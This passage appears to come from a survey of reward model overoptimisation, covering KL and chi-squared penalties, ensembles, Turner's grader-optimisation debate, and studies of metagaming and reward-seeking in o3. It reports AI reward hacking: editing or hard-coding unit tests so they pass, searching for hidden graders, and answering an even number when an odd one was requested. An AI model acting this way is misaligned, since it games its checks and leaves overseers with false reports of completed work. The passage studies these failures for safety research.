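Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero in the situations that the starting policy visits. It measures the difference between two policies by the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)

where the average is over the situations the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. To derive the bound, measure both rewards in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error W, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Therefore

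gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the starting policy. The table applies this condition to the one-in-10,000 flaw, with a true reward of −5 and a proxy reward of 10, for which ρ is 0.989.

| Policy | Responses with the flaw | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain |
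|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 3.6 | 49 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 57% | 4.8 | 3,271 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Always the flaw | 100% | 9.2 | 9,999 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The quantiliser and the policy with a KL penalty have almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy, but the quantiliser is much better than the starting policy and the KL-penalised policy is much worse. Their chi-squared divergences differ clearly. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response has become, so a policy can concentrate on one very rare response while its KL divergence stays small.

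The usual penalty in RLHF compares the actions two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that for tasks with many steps, it should compare the situations the policies reach and not just their actions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the starting policy when only actions are compared, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

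They tested the penalties in five environments, each with a flawed proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Best KL penalty | Best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
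| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up worse than the starting policy. Chi-squared did better than KL in all five environments but the pandemic simulator, though the two were close everywhere except the tomato task, and the difference for the language model was smaller than the variation between runs. Comparing situations instead of actions made a bigger difference for glucose control and pandemic policy, where the usual KL penalty barely improved on the starting policy.

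Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do. But the chi-squared penalties performed well over a wider range of coefficients than the usual KL penalty. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

### Scoring responses pessimistically

A developer can also lower the reward for responses whose score is uncertain, so that the optimiser gains little from them. The common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of reward models that differ only in their random starting points or the order of their data. Disagreement between their scores indicates uncertainty, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

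Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose all five models give response A a 2, while four give response B a 1 and the fifth gives it a 9. B's average is 2.6, so an optimiser that uses the average picks B and exploits the fifth model's mistake, whereas both cautious methods score A higher.

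The experiment used small reward models, a much larger gold reward model, and preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods avoided it. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, and a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

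Ensembles fail when their members share an error. If five reward models each overrate 10% of bad responses, and their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same bad response in 1 of 100,000 cases. If they all make the same mistakes, all five overrate the same 10% of bad responses, and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors among reward models in practice. They pretrained the same language model five times and made five reward models from each copy. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built on different copies ranked different answers first among the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles drawn from different copies worked better than ensembles built on one copy. When the largest reward models were used to choose between summaries, the chosen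 summary beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with an ensemble from different copies, 87.3% with an ensemble from one copy and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles shared biases. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the non-preferred answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. A policy trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well on borderline cases, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A cautious way of combining their scores can't correct this, because the scores are all wrong in the same way.

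Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't rely on disagreement between reward models. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation ρ with the proxy in the starting policy's situations, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the worst possible gain in true reward is

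ρ × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

The policy maximises this quantity, so training doesn't need a separate adversary. Liu and colleagues compared the method with Laidlaw's in the same five environments. In the table, zero is the starting policy's average, and the worst cases exclude situations the starting policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward, Laidlaw | True reward, Liu | Worst case, Laidlaw | Worst case, Liu |
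|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control (true reward in thousands) | 6.0 | 6.3 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The new method has a better worst case in every environment, but a lower true reward in three of them. Its worst case is below zero in every environment, so it can't guarantee a policy at least as good as the starting one. But after Liu and colleagues more thoroughly trained the network that estimates the divergence, Laidlaw's method had the best worst case of all in the tomato task.

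The developer also has to guess ρ. If the guess is too low, training guards against implausible true rewards and the policy becomes too conservative. If it is too high, the policy relies too much on the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, and they used 0.4 for the language model.

### The price of restraint

All these methods give up some performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that making agents optimise less strongly loses too much performance for the safety it adds, because it restricts good plans and bad ones alike. In Laidlaw's traffic and glucose experiments, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement obtained by training directly on the true reward, but in the pandemic experiment it achieved only about 20%. That is still much better than training without a penalty, so the objection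 is strongest when the reward model is accurate enough to withstand more optimisation than the developer allows.

Competition makes it harder for companies to keep the optimiser weak. In the best-of-n calculation, average quality kept rising slightly while the flaw became much more common. A company that tested only average quality would see the improvement and miss the flaw, and a more cautious competitor would look slightly worse. But competition favours restraint when overoptimisation is obvious to users, as it was with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

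The guarantees also depend on a safe starting policy. If one in 100 of that policy's actions is harmful, the guarantee for q = 0.01 allows every action the quantiliser chooses to be harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Imitating people may give a reasonable starting point for everyday tasks, but it is less clear what to trust for tasks nobody has done before.

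Restraining the optimiser is better suited to improving what a model can already do than to teaching it new skills. If the starting policy solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of around one in a billion to solve it reliably. The limit on expected harm is then around a billion times the baseline, which is too high to offer much protection.

### Intricate exploits and simple ones

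In 2025 Beren Millidge distinguished between two kinds of exploit, and the distinction helps to show where restraint works. An intricate exploit is more complicated than the behaviour the designers want. In an Atari game, for example, an odd sequence of twitches might crash part of the emulator and produce a huge score. A simple exploit is less complicated than the intended behaviour. One example is finding and editing a program's test file so that the tests always pass. Millidge presented this as an early idea and had not tested it.

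Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that work in many settings, so Millidge expects intricate exploits to become less of a problem as models grow and train on more varied tasks. Penalties for complexity or for moving away from the starting policy discourage these exploits further. But the same tendency favours simple exploits, such as editing the tests, which works on almost any programming task and can be easier than writing the program. A model that solves tasks honestly may switch to cheating once it has explored enough.

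KL divergence gives a rough measure of how much a policy differs from the starting policy. A policy that always does something the starting policy did with probability p has a divergence of at least log(1/p). Always producing the high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would require a divergence of about 1,340 nats, so even a weak penalty prevents it. But suppose a starting policy edits the tests in one attempt out of 1,000 and solves the problem in one out of a million. Always editing the tests requires a divergence of at least 6.9 nats, and always solving the problem requires at least 13.8, so any limit high enough to let the policy always solve the problem also lets it always cheat.

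Some exploits require even less KL divergence. If the chat assistant in Eisenstein's experiment began by writing lists 8% of the time, as in its preference data, raising the figure to 50% could require as little as 0.6 nats. A limit tight enough to prevent that would also keep the policy from learning much.

Millidge expects the drawbacks of restraining the optimiser to grow as models improve, because a more capable model finds simple exploits more easily and so needs tighter limits. The alternative is to make cheating harder than doing the task, for instance by hiding the tests or generating unpredictable new ones. This is feasible for many programming tasks, but Millidge doubts that it works everywhere, since flattering a user may always be easier than solving the user's problem.

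## The view that an agent should not aim at the reward model's score

Collecting new judgements and limiting the optimiser both defend against a search for the reward model's errors. In a series of essays in 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers could avoid the most dangerous kind of search altogether, because it comes from one particular design, an agent whose goal is to receive a high evaluation.

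### The actor and the grader

Turner criticises alignment proposals that combine an *actor*, which proposes plans, with a *grader*, which evaluates them. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. The grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the developer trains the actor to look for the plan with the highest prediction. Turner calls this *grader-optimisation*, meaning that the actor tries mainly or only to increase the grader's output.

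The problem arises even if training works perfectly. An actor that has fully learned its assigned goal cares only about the grader's predictions, not about diamonds themselves. Suppose the best honest plan gets a prediction of 1,000 diamonds, while another plan includes a passage that confuses the grader into predicting a billion. The second plan is better by the standard of the actor's goal. The more plans the actor can consider, and the better it understands the grader, the more likely it is to find such a passage.

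Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or a child who cares about whether she would rate him as hard-working and chooses plans by consulting a mental model of her. At first the two children behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model of her slightly overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, and the child who follows it starts to work less and spend more time near the teacher. If that child became superintelligent, he would look for whatever argument or odd pattern of chalk marks made the model give the highest possible rating.

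The grader can be a calculation inside the actor, such as an estimate of what a wise person would say about the plan, rather than a separate machine that the actor could tamper with. Turner expects a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, just as it would exploit one for human values. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the actor-grader design rather than the complexity of the goal.

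Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". It is unnecessary only if there is a workable alternative.

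### An agent that values diamonds itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that chooses plans because it expects them to lead to diamonds. This agent can still misjudge plans. But if it can think about its own thinking, it will predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgement would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to search for them. A grader-optimiser does have a reason to search for plans that fool the grader, because its goal is a high score from the grader.

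Turner accepts that this agent will sometimes pick a plan because it overestimated the plan's value. This is the *optimiser's curse*, which is closely related to regressional Goodhart. The effect is usually mild for a person choosing between three research projects. Turner claims that an agent with its own values keeps the effect mild, while a grader-optimiser makes it as strong as possible.

According to Turner, the values also don't have to be exactly right. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy may have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy on seeing it or planning to buy some when hungry, and would still value candy after losing one of them. By contrast, a single badly overrated plan can ruin the result when a powerful actor searches for the highest grade.

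### Reward that shapes an agent and reward that an agent wants

This view is compatible with using scores in training. If a developer rewards a robot whenever it touches a diamond, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led the robot to touch it. The resulting robot might want diamonds, shiny objects or reward. In all three cases the algorithm has optimised the robot for reward, but only a robot that wants reward is trying to get it. Turner would use reward to produce a robot that wants diamonds.

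The simulated robot that learned a backflip from human comparisons may be an example. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the comments on one of the essays, suggested that the robot's network contains instructions for doing a backflip and nothing about pleasing a grader. If so, the comparisons shaped the robot's behaviour without becoming its goal.

The writer Gwern Branwen disputes how widely the distinction applies. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is a clear case.

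### Whether the conflict has only moved

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had described one case of a more general problem. In nearly every alignment proposal, people supply information about what is good, and that information determines which plans the AI system selects. If something goes wrong between those two steps, the system selects strongly for something slightly different. A grader-optimiser can fail by fooling its grader, and Turner's agent can fail by learning the wrong values. The mother might hope for a child who values hard work but get one who values challenge and takes harder and harder courses while their grades fall.

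Turner answered that small differences in values don't have to end badly. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds. Shah worried about a different kind of error. A developer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it. The developer might also reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which happened to produce diamonds in training, and the agent might later fill the universe with quartz. The agent would pursue these values with all its intelligence, so a small error in training could have a very large effect.

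Turner also objected that grader-optimisation sets parts of a system against each other, since the actor tries to fool the grader and the grader tries not to be fooled. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Turner's agent has a similar conflict, but with the developer. The agent's idea of a diamond may differ from the developer's, so what the agent regards as a clever way to make diamonds may look to the developer like an exploit. After further discussion, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that the essays were not criticising every agent that uses a grader.

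Foster defended Turner's design by arguing that it requires fewer things to go right. Both designs require the developer to instil the intended motivation, but a grader-optimiser also needs a grader that it can't defeat, because it has an incentive to manipulate the grader even when its training has gone to plan.

Shah thought these two requirements came from the same problem of judging a model's plans accurately. A developer who could do that well enough to instil the right values could probably also build a good enough grader. Shah admitted that the argument was loose, because an 80% solution might be enough to instil values while a grader-optimiser might need one better than 99%. If there is such a gap, it favours Turner's design. The developer has to judge only the plans that come up in training, while a grader-optimiser keeps searching for as long as it runs.

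By the end of the exchange, Foster agreed that the advantage of Turner's design wasn't obvious but still found it more promising. Shah leaned towards grader-optimisers for some tasks because people often don't know in advance what they want. An evaluator that doesn't settle whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people work out which they prefer. Shah also expected most near-future AI systems to have direct goals of the kind Turner recommends, even if developers trained them with methods such as debate.

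Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the first essay, asked how anyone would instil the intended value. Turner didn't know how to do it perfectly, but pointed out that some people care about working hard for its own sake, so a mind can have that kind of value. Turner suggested starting with a pretrained AI model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. This doesn't fully answer the question, since Shah's examples show how the same procedure could produce an agent that values something else.

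Dai also argued that people are not a reassuring example, because they invent cults and dangerous ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that it wrongly judges to be good. Turner replied that people consider only a few plans at a time and steer away from dangerous ones, but he took Dai's examples as evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than assumed in the essay.

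If one plan in 10,000 would deceive the agent, an agent that considers three plans has a 0.03% chance of finding a deceptive one. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance rises to 26%. If the agent can steer its thinking so that only one plan in a million is deceptive, the chance over 1,000 decisions falls to 0.3%. Turner's argument gives a reason to expect the proportion of deceptive plans to be low, but a very capable agent may consider so many plans that it still finds some.

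### A planner that searches against its own value function

The same disagreement arose in an online forum, where someone asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to withstand an adversary. The questioner understood why a public chatbot needs this, since some users try to break it. But it seemed odd to them to plan for a system that tries to break its own safety properties, because its designers would already have made a serious mistake.

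On one account, the adversary is the agent's own planner. The agent is made of three networks: one predicts what will happen in the world, one suggests promising actions, and one, the value function, estimates how good an outcome is. The agent searches possible futures and takes the action that leads to the outcome with the highest estimate. If the value function badly overrates some outcomes, the search will tend to find them, even though no part of the agent aims to do harm.

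Suppose the value function can't tell diamonds from a cheap imitation, and the agent's budget covers either 100 diamonds or 10,000 imitations. Once the agent thinks of making imitations, that plan scores 100 times higher than making diamonds. The agent's reluctance to deceive itself doesn't help, because by its own values the imitations are diamonds. The same answer compared this with an agent that wants a million dollars. That agent would reject a plan to tamper with its own mind to believe it was rich, since it can foresee that it wouldn't have the money. But if it had learned to count counterfeit notes as money, it would see nothing wrong with printing them.

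A critic of this answer doubted that the agent would think of imitations, because training rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds and making imitations takes different steps. The critic also argued that an agent normally asks its planner how to achieve something specific, such as getting to a shop, and has no reason to ask what would maximise its value function. The answer's author thought an intelligent agent would find the idea anyway, just as someone who cares about saving lives might think of uploading people's minds to a computer even if nothing in their experience involved it.

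The two agreed that an agent that picks actions by searching for the highest value estimate is optimising its value function, but they disagreed about whether capable agents will work that way. The critic compared a better design to drawing 10,000 pictures from a generator of realistic faces and keeping the five that a face detector rates highest. Those five would almost certainly be faces, whereas a direct search over all possible images could find meaningless patterns that the detector rates even higher.

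This is best-of-n with a different kind of output. Choosing one picture from 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, which is safe only if finding a meaningless pattern takes more than that. A commenter on one of Turner's essays similarly compared the approach to quantilisation. To that extent, Turner's agent is safe for the same reason as a restrained optimiser, and it faces the same trade-off between safety and finding unusually good plans.

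### What this means for a reward model used in training

Turner's argument is about the trained policy's goals, but the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever those goals are. The agent that stopped at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* probably had no concept of a reward model, yet training still led it to exploit one. Avoiding grader-optimisation therefore removes one source of pressure on the reward model, but not the pressure from the training algorithm.

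Turner later drew a related distinction between *specification gaming*, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring outputs, and *reward optimisation*, in which it tries to raise the reward for its own sake. Writing the expected answers to unit tests directly into a program is specification gaming. Turner thinks that almost all the reward hacking seen so far in language models is specification gaming, and that the 2022 essays did not rule it out.

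Errors in the reward model can become errors in the agent's values. Some training algorithms use a second network, called a critic, to estimate future reward and guide the policy's updates. The forum answer imagined a critic that overrates blue diamonds. The policy learns to prefer blue diamonds, and if it later finds blue paint, it may start painting diamonds blue, even without any information about the critic.

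In other respects, Turner's view requires less of the reward model. If the policy isn't looking for errors in the reward model, the reward model has to be accurate only about what the policy does during training, much as Greenblatt argued. It doesn't have to be accurate about every plan the policy could think of after deployment.

This advantage disappears if the policy starts to reason about the reward model. Suppose the reward model has the flaw described earlier, and the policy exploits it by chance once in 10,000 responses. If the policy reasons about how it will be graded in 1% of its responses, and finds and exploits the flaw in a tenth of those, responses that exploit the flaw become about 11 times as common. According to Shang and colleagues, a response influences training in proportion to its current probability, so these responses would also have about 11 times as much influence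 on the next update.

### Whether trained models reason about their graders

Turner originally expected reward-seeking to be unlikely because an agent would have to develop it early in training, before it had learned anything about reward. Turner no longer endorses that argument for language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the model's existing reasoning about reward. A model might also have learned from that text that intelligent AI systems try to maximise reward, and come to behave that way.

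Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task as described, such as hidden tests or a possible monitor. They examined o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, during part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training.

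Metagaming became more common over this period in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks, so the model was reasoning about graders much more often than exploiting them.

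Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table shows how often the model's reasoning included metagaming on three tests.

| Test | Before alignment training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Records that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misaligned actions also fell from 95.2% to 0.7% on the test with falsified records. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

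A model that reasons about its grader doesn't necessarily act on that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority, such as the model's developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

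The measure is how often the copy that believes graders reward list comprehensions uses them, minus how often the other copy does. If the copies used them in 90% and 20% of answers, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the developer, and negative for one that followed the developer. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that the same approach could measure other tendencies that a model might hide if it suspected a test.

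The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over o3's reinforcement learning, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively small. The effect also appeared outside programming style. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and a late version's decision depended far more than an early version's on what it believed graders reward. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

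In another example, a late version of a model in training was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that only a model close to wanting reward in the current task would hack the reward so openly. A model that wanted influence after deployment would probably behave well here, because developers can easily find and remove such an obvious fault.

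Some people dispute what metagaming means. A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* objects to the idea of reasoning outside a scenario's narrative, because any capable language model has to work out where its input came from. This objection has some force against counts of suspicious-sounding thoughts, but less against the contrastive experiment, which measures what a model does when only its beliefs about the authorities change.

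These results don't refute Turner's claim that reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues also covers a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. Disproving this would require a model that, across varied tasks, chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. When Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to alter its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

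Why a policy aims for a high score matters little for the security of the reward model. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the reward model has a reason to look for errors that it would otherwise find only by chance. Developers can't avoid grader-optimisation just by deciding not to design for it, because ordinary training may push a policy towards it.

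## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Greenblatt would refit a reward model before a policy is optimised too far against it, and supporters of restraint would stop optimising at that point. Both need to know how much optimisation is too much. If the optimiser is a serious adversary, the limit should come early, and earlier still for more capable policies. Experimenters have measured this limit in several settings, usually with a large reward model in place of human judges.

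### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true reward against the amount of optimisation. Measuring true reward with human judges would have been very expensive, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many judgements. So they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold reward model, treating its scores as the true reward.

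Gao and colleagues used the gold model to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons, labelling the response it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting policy.

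As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The pattern is clear only in averages over many questions. For example, one question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

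### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.) To find the peak of each curve, set its slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

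d = α / (2β), where the gold reward is α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β × exp(α/β − 1)

The table shows what this means for some made-up coefficients.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
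| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.18 | 7.7 | 1.39 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.36 | 35 | 2.13 | 259 |

Reducing β by a tenth increases the KL divergence at the peak by about a quarter for best-of-n and about three quarters for reinforcement learning. A developer who estimates the coefficients slightly wrong could therefore stop a reinforcement learning run much too early or too late. Stopping somewhat late does little harm, though, because both curves are flat near the top.

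The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first. The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the share of the optimisation that goes into selecting noise. The coefficient β describes how quickly the gains from further optimisation shrink. They attribute this mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

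This division may be too neat. A reader of an online summary of the paper doubted that Goodhart effects separate so cleanly, and leogao, the paper's first author, replied that some regressional effects do but the rest is blurry. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version without this defect, but it predicted results at larger distances much less accurately.

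The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the gold scores in a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They found no comparably good formula for the proxy reward, which is the only one of the two rewards that a developer can observe without asking people.

### What moves the peak

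Larger proxies could bear more optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. The initial gains were therefore about the same for each proxy but lasted longer with the larger ones. Because the trends are smooth, a developer could measure a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one.

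More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Above it, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many different comparisons helped a great deal. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size.

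Gao and colleagues trained policies with various KL penalties and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did not change the distance at which gold reward peaked. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but stopping an unpenalised run at that distance would have given the same gold reward. At a given distance, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward.

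This finding is less certain than the curves. leogao reported that it also appeared in other environments but disappeared with some other training settings. He guessed that penalised runs find additional exploits because they take more steps to cover the same distance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance but takes more training steps to reach it. Sources agree more about weak penalties. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of the proxy's errors on the ideal policy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

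The curves also give a rough estimate of how much Greenblatt's strategy could gain. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, refits the reward model after each round, and finds the same α and β every time. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refitting adds βd log k. With the coefficients in the third row of the table, splitting the distance to the original peak into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to 3.0. In this model, refitting counteracts the β term but not the loss already included in α. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains. The diminishing gains in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's experiment suggest that it may fail after only a few rounds.

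### Distance is a poor way to compare optimisers

Reinforcement learning peaks at a much greater distance from the starting policy than best-of-n does, but this doesn't mean that a reward model is safer against reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way without changing either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

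When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher. A safe budget in nats for one method therefore can't be transferred to the other.

The usual formula for best-of-n can also overstate the distance, because it is close only when draws rarely repeat, as Beirami and colleagues showed. With 60,000 draws, repeats are probably rare for long answers, but perhaps not for a two-word answer to a riddle.

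### Larger policies did not exploit the reward model more

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy overoptimises the same reward model sooner, as it should if better AI makes reward models less safe. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward, gained less from optimisation, and diverged less in the same number of training steps. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

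One possible explanation treats reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy is a better prior because it models good human answers more accurately, but the evidence has as strong an effect on it as on a smaller one.

A "stronger optimiser" can mean one that searches further or one that is a more capable model. Searching further leads to more exploitation of the reward model, as the falling part of every curve shows, but a more capable model that searched equally far did not exploit it more. This weakens the claim that each advance in AI automatically cancels the benefit of a better reward model, since a developer could use a larger policy without letting it search further.

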